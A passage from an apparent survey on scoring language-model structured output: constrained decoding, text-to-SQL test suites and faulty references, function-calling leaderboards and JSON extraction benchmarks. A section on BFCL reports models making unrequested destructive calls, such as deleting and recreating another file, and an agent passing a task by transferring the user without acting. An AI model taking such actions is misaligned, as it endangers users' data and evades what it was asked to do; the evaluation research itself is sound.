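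Constraints sometimes improve a program's behaviour. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, with a correct loop but no `return` statement after it. TypeScript requires a value on every path, so the type checker prevented the model from ending the function there. The model then added `return 1`, which was the correct fallback.

The gains were larger when the models had to repair programs. Mündler and colleagues gave them only programs that did not compile, together with the error messages, so there was much more for the constraints to fix. Type constraints raised the pass rate by an average of 37% in relative terms, and Gemma 2 2B's pass rate on HumanEval rose from 11.6% to 20.9%.

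However, the method used in this study could not have lowered the pass rates. The checker doesn't support all of TypeScript. To imitate one that does, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that already compiled and regenerated only the others, with constraints. A program that doesn't compile has already failed its tests, so replacing it can't lower the pass rate. Some of the replaced programs might also have compiled on a second try without constraints.

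### Constraining every program from the start

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, used the same checker and the same six models, but applied the constraints to every program from its first token. They ran each HumanEval setting ten times. At temperature 0.1, the results for the same three models were:

| Model | Compiled, without and with constraints | Pass rate, without and with constraints |
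|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% → 90.7% | 35.7% → 32.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6% → 94.9% | 50.3% → 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% → 90.9% | 82.3% → 72.3% |

Constraints lowered the pass rate in every tested combination of model, benchmark and temperature, and all but two of the drops were statistically significant. CodeLlama's pass rate fell even though more of its programs compiled.

The two studies are consistent. The earlier one used constraints as a fallback, so they could not affect a program that was already correct. In the later study, the checker ran while the model was writing and could block correct programs as well as incorrect ones.

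This happened because the checker is incomplete, meaning it rejects some valid programs. It doesn't support imports, user-defined types, or calls to functions defined later in the program. TypeScript allows all three, and the models use them. Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

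On HumanEval problem 107, which asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to n, the constrained model produced a program that compiled but counted the wrong things. Without constraints, the model wrote a main function that calls `isPalindrome` and defined `isPalindrome` below it, which TypeScript allows. With constraints, after the model had written `is`, the checker blocked the rest of the name because no such function existed yet. The model instead completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. In other cases, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens or time.

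To see how often the checker pushed models into unlikely code, Biagiola and colleagues compared programs by their mean log-probability, the measure that Chen and colleagues had used to choose among samples. At temperature 0.1, constrained programs were significantly less likely than unconstrained ones on 22.5% of tasks, and more likely on 1.8%. For Gemma 2 2B, they found no such difference on the problems it solved both with and without constraints. This supports their explanation, because it suggests that constraints do little harm when the checker doesn't push the model into unlikely code.

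Running out of tokens or time can't explain the whole loss, because it affected 3.5% of Qwen's constrained runs at temperature 0.1, while the pass rate fell by ten points. The rest must come from valid programs that did the wrong thing, like the one with `isNaN`, and from faults in the software. Biagiola and colleagues mention that the checker sometimes crashed, so part of the loss may be specific to this implementation.

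### Fitting the model to the checker

One remedy is to train the model to avoid code that the checker does not support. Biagiola and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if a program passed the checker and 0 if it did not. They trained on the problems for which fewer than 10% of the model's solutions had passed. After training, the checker accepted 92% of the model's unconstrained programs on HumanEval, up from 72%.

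The training narrowed the gap in pass rates but did not give constrained generation an advantage. Qwen's constrained HumanEval score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score of 82.0%. Gemma's two scores became almost equal, at 32.1% and 32.8%, but only because the unconstrained score fell by about three points. The reward did not depend on whether a program worked, so the training could favour programs that satisfied the checker but did the wrong thing. The final scores also include the problems used for training, so they may overstate how well the remedy would work on new ones.

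### What a complete grammar adds

The other remedy is a checker that accepts every valid output. That is hard to build for TypeScript, so Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, in which a typical line is `port = 80`. They adapted 100 tasks from a JSON benchmark and scored the share of outputs that matched the reference document exactly. They first used a complete grammar and then removed single features from it:

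| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Grammar without comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Grammar without a space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The paper reports relative gains from the complete grammar of 54% for Gemma and 2.5% for Qwen2.5, or 16.8 points and 1.0 point. The newest model gained nothing because it hardly ever made a syntax error. These gains are for documents, not programs, so we can't conclude that a complete TypeScript checker would raise HumanEval scores by as much.

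Forbidding the space before `=` reduced the newest model's score by 97%, even though `port= 80` means the same as `port = 80`. Most of the model's outputs hit the time limit. Forbidding comments made no difference. The harm from forbidding a feature therefore depends on how strongly the model tends to use it, even if the format doesn't need it.

The grammar was complete, but it missed some errors, such as duplicate keys, which TOML forbids but a grammar can't check for. Of 1,000 documents that Qwen2.5 wrote without constraints, 102 were invalid, and 66 of those had conflicting keys. Biagiola and colleagues recommend that designers who can't make a checker both sound and complete should prioritise soundness, so that it accepts only valid outputs. That makes sense for somebody who needs a guarantee. But their results favour completeness for raising scores: the TOML grammar let some errors through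 and still raised them, whereas the TypeScript checker let few through and lowered them.

### Telling the model what is wrong

Constrained decoding also gives the model no explanation for a blocked token, and it can't undo earlier text. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, show why this matters with a Rust function that formats a message. A simplified version of its first lines, with other names, is:

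```rust
let header = &message[..8];
message.drain(..8);
let urgent = header.starts_with("URGENT");
```

The first line makes `header` refer to the first eight bytes of the message, the second deletes those bytes, and the third reads `header`. Rust's ownership rules forbid this because the text that `header` refers to may have changed. The easiest fix is to make `header` a separate copy in the first line.

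A constrained decoder would first intervene at the dot after `header` in the third line, because until then `header` could still be the start of a longer name, such as that of a function the program defines later. By that point the decoder can't change the first line, so it can only force the model to extend `header` into a longer, unlikely name.

*Generative Compilation* instead sends the unfinished program to the ordinary Rust compiler. A small program first closes the open brackets and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the error message and the unfinished code, and can go back and change even the first line.

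The method aims never to reject a partial program that could still become valid, which avoids the problem with `isPalindrome`. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved this property for a small language modelled on Rust and gave an informal argument for Rust itself. As a result, the method misses some errors until more of the program is written, but the compiler still checks the finished program.

The tests covered seven models translating C code into Rust and using recently changed libraries. The method reduced compiler errors and raised correctness in most combinations of model and task, compared with giving compiler feedback only after the whole file was finished. It also works with commercial models whose users cannot see or change token probabilities. Constrained decoding needs that access, so only the provider can apply it to such models, as some providers already do for JSON.

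### When invalid code is the main problem

Ensuring valid syntax and types can raise a pass rate by at most the share of samples that don't compile, which is tiny for strong models on short Python problems. The two best models in Kadam's 2026 test solved about 96% of HumanEval+, so fixing invalid code could add only about four points even if it caused every remaining failure.

Validity can still be useful on its own. Li and colleagues at Netflix used constrained decoding to generate new abilities for video game characters while the game runs, when nobody reviews the code and a crash would interrupt play. They used a restricted, strictly typed version of the language Lua and designed the available functions so that valid scripts also finish and run without errors. This guarantee doesn't cover what an ability does, so a script meant to harm an enemy could heal it instead.

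In Cheng and colleagues' tests of the new language Cangjie, invalid code was the main obstacle. Adding the syntax summary to the prompt raised the number of HumanEval tasks for which GPT-5's code compiled from 12 to 110 out of 164, and 105 of those 110 programs passed. On the harder ClassEval tasks, code that compiled was less often correct. GPT-5 working as an agent wrote code that compiled for 67.9% of these tasks, but more than half of those programs were wrong.

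## Scoring database queries and function calls

A database query can also run without an error yet return rows that don't answer the user's question. Text-to-SQL benchmarks test for this. Each example has a question in ordinary language, a database and a reference query, and the model has to write a query that answers the question. Spider, from 2018, and the newer BIRD are two widely used benchmarks.

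### Three ways to score a query

Suppose a user asks which people are at least 34 years old. The reference query is `SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34`, and the table `people` has three rows:

| name | age |
|---|---|
| Alice | 41 |
| Ben | 29 |
| Carla | 52 |

The reference query returns Alice and Carla. There are three main ways to compare a model's query with it:

- **Exact set match**, Spider's original official score, splits both queries into clauses and checks whether they have the same ones, in any order.
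- **Execution accuracy** runs both queries on one database and compares the results.
- **Test-suite accuracy** runs both queries on many databases and requires the same results on all of them.

Now suppose one model writes the condition `age > 34` and another writes `NOT (age < 34)`. To tell them apart, we can add a fourth row, for Dana, who is exactly 34:

| Model's condition | Same clauses as the reference? | Same result on the three rows? | Same result with Dana added? |
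|---|---|---|---|
| `age > 34` | No | Yes | No, Dana is missing |
| `NOT (age < 34)` | No | Yes | Yes |

Exact set match rejects both queries, which is a false fail for `NOT (age < 34)` because that query is correct. Execution accuracy on the original three rows accepts both, including the wrong `age > 34`, which is a false pass. Only the comparison that includes Dana scores both queries correctly.

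Ideally, a scorer would accept a query q only if it gave the same result as the reference query g on every possible database w:

result(q, w) = result(g, w) for all w

No algorithm can decide whether two SQL queries are equivalent in every case. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, therefore approximate equivalence by comparing the queries' results on a small set of databases. A query equivalent to the reference passes on any such set, so test-suite accuracy can overestimate the share of equivalent queries but cannot underestimate it.

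### Databases that expose near misses

The difficulty is in finding databases with rows like Dana's. Zhong and colleagues do this without seeing any model's answers:

1. They make near variants of the reference query, which they call neighbours, by changing one thing at a time. They might replace `>=` with `>`, 34 with 33 or one column name with another, or delete part of the query. Spider's reference queries have 94 neighbours each on average.
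2. They generate 1,000 random databases for each database design. The values must have the right types, and references between tables must work, so a person's home state has to appear in the table of states. Some values come from the reference query or are close to one of its values, such as 34 and 35.
3. They go through the random databases and keep one only if it gives a different result for some neighbour that none of the databases kept so far could separate from the reference.

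They change only one thing at a time because two changes can cancel out. Changing both the operator and the number in `age >= 34` could produce `age > 33`, which means the same thing for whole numbers.

On average, this leaves 42 databases per query. Spider's original databases could not distinguish 5% of the neighbours from the reference query, but with 1,000 random databases the share fell below 1%. Most of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the reference query. One neighbour that was not equivalent selected dogs whose age was at most the average, instead of below it. A random database would reveal the difference only if it contained a dog of exactly average age.

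Zhong and colleagues then scored 21 sets of model answers to Spider's 1,034 development questions. They used test-suite accuracy as the standard for judging the other two scores:

| Score | False passes (average) | False passes (worst model) | False fails (average) | False fails (worst model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set match | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Execution accuracy on one database | 6.5% | 9.0% | None, by definition | None, by definition |

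The paper's abstract gives an average false-fail rate of 2.5%, and its text gives a worst-case false-pass rate of 8%. Both scores were less accurate on complex queries. On the hardest questions, an average of 11.0% of answers passed on the single database but failed the test suite.

The standard seems reliable. Zhong and colleagues read 100 random answers that the test suite accepted and exact set match rejected, and all 100 were equivalent to the reference query. With only 100 answers checked, the true error rate for such answers could still be as high as about 4%. The comparison also ignores wrong constants because Spider's official score did, so a query for people over 43 could count as correct when the user had asked for people over 34.

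The figures for exact set match come from a repaired version of Spider's official script, which had a bug that made it ignore the conditions for joining tables. The repair raised the correlation between the script's ranking of the 21 models and the test-suite ranking from 0.40 to 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. Execution accuracy on one database had an even higher correlation, 0.98, so its many false passes hardly changed the ranking.

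This method resembles how EvalPlus adds tests to Python problems and then picks a small subset. Both run a reference solution on generated inputs, which for SQL are whole databases, and use altered copies of the reference to decide which inputs to keep. Other models' wrong programs were a better guide than altered copies for Python, but altered copies may be enough for SQL, perhaps because a query is short and many mistakes amount to one wrong clause. Even a single random database gave the same verdicts as the full suite on all 21 sets of answers. Zhong and colleagues still recommend the full suite because no single database distinguishes the reference from every altered copy.

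Testing on more databases cannot make up for missing information about what the data mean. In a table of basketball results, a column that records whether team A won should agree with the scores, but in a random database it may not. A query that compares the scores would then fail, although it would be correct on any real data. A user who asks for the oldest person might also accept a list of names and ages, oldest first, but the test suite would reject it.

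### When the reference query is wrong

All three scores depend on the reference query. Liu and colleagues found that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were faulty, and audits of newer benchmarks have found far higher error rates. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited Mini-Dev, a 498-question subset of BIRD, and 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider's harder successor.

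They started with an AI agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model, that ran its own queries on each database to check the reference. Two of the researchers independently reviewed every example it flagged, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. They then searched for similar errors elsewhere in the same databases. For BIRD, they also included 161 errors that the company Arcwise had already reported:

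| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Examples audited | 498 | 121 |
| Flagged by the agent | 274 | 79 |
| Confirmed by the researchers | 228 | 70 |
| Faulty after all steps | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

In both benchmarks, 58% of the faulty examples involved a misunderstanding of the data or the database's structure. In one BIRD database, for example, an event can have several budget entries, but some reference queries did not sum them. Other examples had wrong background knowledge, such as a note that "K-12" means grades 1 to 12, when it also includes kindergarten. One Spider 2.0 query gave latitude and longitude in the wrong order, so it searched for weather data in the wrong place.

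These percentages include vague questions as well as wrong queries. Ambiguity affected 30% of the faulty BIRD examples and 24% of the faulty Spider 2.0 ones, sometimes alongside other errors. The Spider 2.0 figure covers only those of the 547 questions that have public reference queries. The Spider 2.0 team updated those queries in October 2025, after the audit, so the figure may not apply to the current version.

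To find out how much the errors affected rankings, Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. They ran 16 open-source systems on both versions:

| System | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
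| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. On 12 questions, correcting the reference query alone changed the mark for its answer from wrong to right. In five of these, the old reference had counted duplicates because it lacked `DISTINCT`. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had left out `DISTINCT` in the same places as the human annotators. A wrong reference can therefore cause one system's correct answers to be marked wrong and another's wrong answers to be marked correct.

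The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32. That figure is imprecise because it is based on 16 systems, and 100 questions are too few to rank systems with similar scores. But the ranking on the uncorrected 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the choice of questions probably does not explain most of the changes. The evidence that the old ranks were unreliable is stronger than the evidence for the exact new ranks.

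Jin and colleagues also changed the data for six questions because wrong queries still returned the right rows. One question asked for the slowest third lap in any French Grand Prix, and the original query sorted the lap times as text. They added a lap of 11:00.365, which sorts before a 2-minute lap as text because 1 comes before 2, so it exposes the wrong query, as Dana's row did. Without the six changes, the new ranking stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.95), so on these questions, wrong references distorted the ranking much more than weak data did.

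### Comparing a function call with accepted answers

Function calling lets a model use other software. The model receives descriptions of the available functions and writes the name of one, with its inputs (called arguments). A separate program then makes the call. The best-known test is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025).

According to the package page *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, version 1 of BFCL tested single requests, and version 2 added material contributed by companies and open-source developers. Version 3 added conversations with several turns, and version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

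For most single requests, BFCL parses the call into a syntax tree and compares the function's name and arguments with a list of accepted answers, without running the call. *ChatGLM* (2024) describes this method in its own evaluation. It is safer and simpler than running thousands of different functions, some of which might send messages or spend money. It also checks values, which a JSON schema usually can't.

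The comparison can still make both kinds of error. Suppose a user wants a phone call at 3 pm New York time, which is 8 pm in London. The list accepts `15:00` or `20:00` for the time, and `New York` or `London` for the zone:

| Model's call | Accepted? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| `schedule_call(time="15:00", zone="New York")` | Yes | Yes |
| `schedule_call(time="3 pm", zone="New York")` | No | Yes, if the function understands "3 pm" |
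| `schedule_call(time="15:00", zone="London")` | Yes | No, it is five hours early |

The false pass occurs because the checker checks each argument separately. Comparing answers with a list of complete calls would prevent it, but the list would have to contain every acceptable combination of argument values. False fails also occur in BFCL itself. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper about choosing the best model for each request, lists several for arguments that contain nested lists or records, including one where no answer could match.

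BFCL's developers also tested some calls by running them, which allows for different ways of writing the same argument. But *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) found the results for web services unreliable because some services were unavailable or limited the number of calls, so a correct call could fail. A wrong call can also pass, just as a wrong query can return the right result on one small table. For example, a request for the weather in the wrong Paris returns the expected answer if it is sunny in both cities.

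Tests of single requests no longer distinguish between the best models. *CaveAgent* (2026) tested models on 1,000 such requests and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored near the maximum. Conversations are much harder. The base model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) scored 95.5% on simple Python calls but completed 26.0% of BFCL's basic conversations.

### Checking the final state

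A model may need several calls to carry out a request in a conversation, and there may be more than one good way to do it. BFCL therefore runs the calls on simulated services, such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading account. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examines how BFCL scores these calls.

BFCL runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. After each user turn, it checks whether the two copies are in the same state and whether the model's results include every result the reference calls returned. A conversation passes only if both checks succeed after every turn. The model can make extra calls, and the order of its calls does not matter unless it changes the outcome.

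Suppose the user asks the model to delete `draft.txt`, and the reference simply deletes it:

| What the model does | BFCL's verdict | What the verdict misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes `draft.txt` | Pass | |
| Also deletes `notes.txt`, then creates it again with the same text | Pass | It put another file at risk |
| Asks whether to delete `draft.txt` permanently | Fail | It may have been sensible to check first |

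The last case fails because BFCL's user is a fixed script that never answers questions. Of the 734 turns in the basic conversations, 322 have a reference solution with at least one destructive call, and none of these solutions includes a request for confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych call a function destructive if it erases or replaces data, transfers money, affects other people or has a physical effect, such as braking a car.

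The comparison also leaves out the parts of a service's state that the simulator marks as private. One of these is the file system's current folder, so a model can end up in the wrong folder and still pass if no later call depends on it.

Kovalenko and Redchych added a stricter score that also requires no destructive calls beyond those in the reference, and no repeats of a call that makes a further change each time. These are some of the results from November 2026 on the 200 basic conversations:

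| Model | BFCL score | Stricter score | Extra destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on BFCL but lower on the stricter score. With only 200 conversations, gaps of this size could be due to chance. The same reversal appeared in all three other versions of the conversations, which had a missing function, missing information or a longer context. Those versions reuse the same 200 conversations, so they are not independent evidence. The study left out larger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 because of the cost of testing.

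Models often used a destructive function when the one they needed was missing. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 extra destructive calls in those conversations. Some extra calls may be harmless, since the count depends on which calls the reference solution uses and on what counts as destructive. Across all four versions, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 such calls by one annotator's definition and 201 by the broadest, which the paper adopted. The definition hardly affected the ranking of the models.

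The program that parses a model's output can determine its score, as it can for code. Phi-4-mini scored zero because BFCL's software found no valid function call in any of the model's replies.

### How often the verdicts are wrong

To measure how many correct attempts fail because the model asks a question, Kovalenko and Redchych replaced BFCL's silent user with a script that gives simple answers. Claude Haiku 5.5's average score over the four versions rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. It passed 84 conversations it had failed before and failed 49 it had passed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Most of the other models did not clearly improve, because they either rarely asked or did not act on the answer.

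Most of the questions were requests for information, not permission. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, Haiku completed only six with the user's approval for every such call. BFCL's scoring would fail a model that always asked first, but none of the models tested does this.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, looked for wrong verdicts of every kind. Three experts reviewed 200 BFCL tasks attempted by MiniMax-M2.7 and disagreed with the official verdict on 40, or 20% (95% interval about 15% to 26%). The rate might differ for a model that makes different mistakes. The paper does not report how many of the 40 were false passes.

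It describes several causes of false fails. BFCL may compare a whole record when only one field matters to the user, or reject a text over its punctuation. BFCL can also end the conversation after a failed turn, before the model can correct its mistake. Of 25 failures examined in detail, 20 were differences in the final state, but some of these were real errors, such as leaving out a required action.

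Final-state scoring can also pass a model that does nothing. In τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, one user wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the user to a human without starting the returns. The expected database was also unchanged, so the agent passed. On 112 tasks from this benchmark, Vaghasiya and colleagues found three false passes and eight false fails. In one false fail, the agent had to report the cost of a traveller's remaining flights. It correctly gave $708, but the scorer searched its reply for "1628", a total that included flights the traveller had asked to cancel.

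Vaghasiya and colleagues propose checking only the parts of the final state that matter to the request, and using a language model to judge qualities such as the tone of a reply. On their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, the method's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases. In the other 19, it failed results that the experts had passed. The tasks and models differed from those in the BFCL audit, so the higher agreement may partly reflect easier cases.

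## Scoring JSON and other formats that do not run

To check whether a JSON record extracted from an email is correct, a scorer needs the original email or a reference answer. The record has no behaviour to test, and it doesn't change any system whose final state a benchmark could check.

### From parsing to comparing values

Suppose a shop receives the message "I ordered two desk lamps, but only one arrived. Maya Okafor". A model has to turn it into a record with three required fields: the customer's name, the item, and the number of items missing, which must be a whole number of at least 1. The reference answer is:

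```json
{"customer": "Maya Okafor", "item": "desk lamp", "missing": 1}
```

The model returns this instead:

```json
{"customer": "Maya Okafor", "item": "desk lamp", "missing": 2}
```

The record parses, fits the schema and has every required field, but the shop would send one lamp too many. A schema that rejects 0 or "one" as the number missing must still accept 2, because 2 will be the right answer for some other customer.

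Here is how five faulty or doubtful records do on each check:

| Difference from the reference | Parses | Fits the schema | Has all fields | Exact values | Partial text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No closing bracket | No | – | – | – | – |
| `"missing": "1"` | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 | 1.00 |
| No `missing` field | Yes | No | No | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| `"missing": 2` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
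| `"item": "lamp"` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 | 0.89 |

The last column shows the average word-overlap score for the three values. Each value's score is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the two versions. "Lamp" against "desk lamp" gets 2 × 1/3, or 0.67. Partial matching suits this case because "lamp" is a much smaller fault than a wrong number.

It can also score a wrong answer above a right one, much as BLEU did for code. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from answers about recorded meetings. One model gave a product's target age as "25 to 35" when the reference was "15 to 35 years", and this wrong answer scored 0.57. Another gave a deadline as "First of December" instead of "December 1st", which is correct but scored only 0.40.

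A scorer can avoid some of this by applying different rules to different fields. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) puts each field's scoring rule in the schema. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts may differ slightly, and a language model judges whether two pieces of free text mean the same thing. The benchmark also distinguishes fields the tested model left out from fields it filled in when the document gave no value, because missing and invented facts cause different problems later.

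Somebody still has to supply the correct values. People spent 67.9 hours writing the reference records for Ferguson and colleagues' 35 documents, including 56 hours on seven financial filings. The alternative is to start with a record and generate a document from it, so that the correct values are known in advance. This takes little work, but the documents may be tidier than real ones.

Comparing text works badly for web pages, diagrams and charts because very different code can produce the same picture. The scorer can instead render the code as an image and have another model answer questions about the image.

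### How StructEval divides its points

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, combine several of these checks. Their benchmark has 2,035 tasks, some of which start from a description and some from data in another format. For text formats such as JSON and YAML, the score is

0.2 × syntax + 0.8 × required fields

where syntax is 1 if the output parses and 0 otherwise, and the other term is the share of required fields that the scorer finds.

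One task asks for data about an invented scientific article: a title, exactly two authors with names and affiliations, a whole number for the year, and a list of keywords. The scorer looks up `title`, `authors[0].name`, `authors[1].affiliation`, `publication.year` and `keywords[2]` in the output. Counting starts at 0, so `keywords[2]` is the third keyword.

These rules check only that a value is present. An answer with three authors and "soon" as the year breaks two of the instructions but scores 1.00. An answer that follows every instruction but lists two keywords scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 4/5, or 0.84, because one rule checks for a third keyword that the task never asked for.

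For formats that produce an image, successful rendering counts for 0.2 of the score and the presence of certain words in the code for 0.1. The other 0.7 depends on GPT-4.1-mini, which receives the image with a list of questions and expected answers and judges which answers fit. Human reviewers checked 397 of these questions and considered 353 answerable from the image. GPT-4.1-mini judged 98.3% of those correctly, but only 13.6% of the other 44.

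One question in the paper's own example can't be answered from the image. It asks for the class of a table row, a label in the HTML code that readers of the page never see. The page has four questions, so a perfect answer could lose 0.175 points on this one.

StructEval's published model scores are out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the strongest models tested, averaged 75.58 out of 100. The tasks are still in use, and *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (Masciari, Orlando et al., 2026) used them to test TOON, a new, more compact alternative to JSON. Models wrote TOON less correctly than the formats they had learned in training, but larger models did better with it.

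### How many schemas an engine can enforce

Constrained decoding can prevent structural errors by blocking invalid tokens, but only if the decoding engine supports every feature the schema uses. Real schemas can limit the length of a list, make text follow a pattern, or require a field only when another is present.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collects 9,558 schemas, mostly from public software projects, and tests six engines on all but the easiest and hardest groups. It counts a schema as declared covered if the engine accepts it without an error, and as empirically covered if the output then fits the schema. The compliance rate is the empirically covered share divided by the declared covered share, and it estimates how far a user can rely on an engine that has accepted a schema.

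These are some of the results for schemas from GitHub, where easy ones have 10 to 30 fields and hard ones 100 to 500:

| Engine | Easy: accepted | Easy: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |

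OpenAI's engine rejected most schemas, but its output almost always matched those it accepted. XGrammar accepted more of the hard schemas than any other engine, but fewer than half of the outputs were valid. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to prepare a schema and 40 more to generate the output, and Outlines often ran out of time.

They also ran the four open engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has examples of valid and invalid records for 45 groups of features. XGrammar accepted invalid records in 38 groups, and Guidance did so in one. The model may still write a valid record when the engine would allow an invalid one.

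The valid-output figures depend partly on the model. The open engines used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, while OpenAI's engine used OpenAI's own model, so its results are not directly comparable with theirs. The test also used only one output per schema, and the engines may have improved in the almost two years since. Guidance, whose project hosts the benchmark, did best overall.

None of these figures depends on whether the values are true, so an engine that produced the record with two missing lamps would get full credit.

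### Valid records with wrong values

The Structured Output Benchmark does compare values. Each task gives the model a text, a question and a schema, and the model answers with a record. There are 5,000 tasks based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on scanned documents and 115 on recorded meetings. The documents and meetings are provided as text, so the scores don't depend on how well the models process images or sound.

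The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of values in the reference record that the model reproduces exactly, in the right place. A record that does not fit the schema gets zero. These are the results for GPT-5.4, which came first of 21 models on the overall score:

| Source | Fits the schema | Values matched | Records wholly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 99.97% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
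| Scanned documents | 92.0% | 54.6% | 10.1% |
| Meetings | 86.9% | 18.0% | Under 1% |
| Combined | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% (without meetings) |

The combined figures give more weight to tasks with complex schemas, but the Wikipedia passages still make up 93% of the total. All 21 models matched values far less often than they passed the schema check, and none matched more than 80.4% of values overall.

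Part of the gap comes from strict scoring. In one task, a passage describes the film director Hal Ashby as American, and a model that writes "United States" gets zero for that value. A list with the right items in the wrong order also loses points. The task's schema also requires a free-text field called `reasoning`. By the benchmark's definitions, every value in the reference counts, so a sound explanation in different words would lose a point and keep the record from counting as fully correct.

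Singh and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching penalizes some faithful answers. They give four examples of real errors and three of differences only in wording, too few to estimate how common each is. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, Singh and colleagues count omitting "Project" from "ISITEK Project" as a real error, but omitting the prefix "ISBN:" from a book number as a difference in wording. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4's combined score rises from 79.8% to 86.9%, still well below its schema pass rate.

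The share of perfect records is low partly because every value in a record must match. If each value had an independent 79.8% chance of matching, a record with four values would be perfect only 41% of the time.

Two design choices also affect which models do well. The researchers turned reasoning off, or set it to the minimum, because they consider this task closer to copying than to problem solving. They also included their own company's model, Interfaze-Beta, which placed sixth in the table.

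### The same gap in other benchmarks

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, found a similar gap with much more lenient scoring. Their 995 test emails are routine office messages, such as sick notes and requests to borrow equipment, each with five to about nine values to extract. GPT-4o generated the records and then wrote emails from them, and the researchers removed or corrected the mismatches they found between the two.

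GPT-4o, included for comparison with 22 open models, scored 0.96 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses and some credit for having the right fields. But only 52% of its records were completely correct. Of the 473 records with errors, 96% had at least one wrong value, and none lacked a required field. GPT-4o also wrote the emails, which may have given it an advantage.

ExtractBench uses long PDFs and shows where models stop achieving high schema pass rates. Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a schema for financial filings with 369 fields, no model produced a single valid record. On a 16-field schema for research papers, only 39% of outputs were valid, because the papers' long reference lists pushed the records past 20,000 tokens. Loan agreements averaging 137 pages caused fewer problems because the models had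 to find only a few facts in each.

In one group of documents, 90% of the outputs were valid, but only 12.5% of fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues used a language model to compare free text, so strict matching of wording is less likely to explain the low pass rate. The near-perfect pass rates in the Structured Output Benchmark are probably due largely to its small schemas, which typically have four or five top-level fields.

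Newer systems get many more values right, at least on short documents. A separate benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), has 370 business documents. Its scoring ignores the order of items in a list and accepts different date formats. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those of more than 50, where models often stopped before the end of a long list. GPT-5.5, working as an agent in OpenAI's Codex, scored 93.6% overall.

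The top score, 95.6%, went to a product made by LlamaIndex, the researchers' own company. For many of the real documents, the reference answer was a value that several AI systems agreed on, so a mistake they all made would count as correct, which may make the scores somewhat too high.

### The dispute over forced formats

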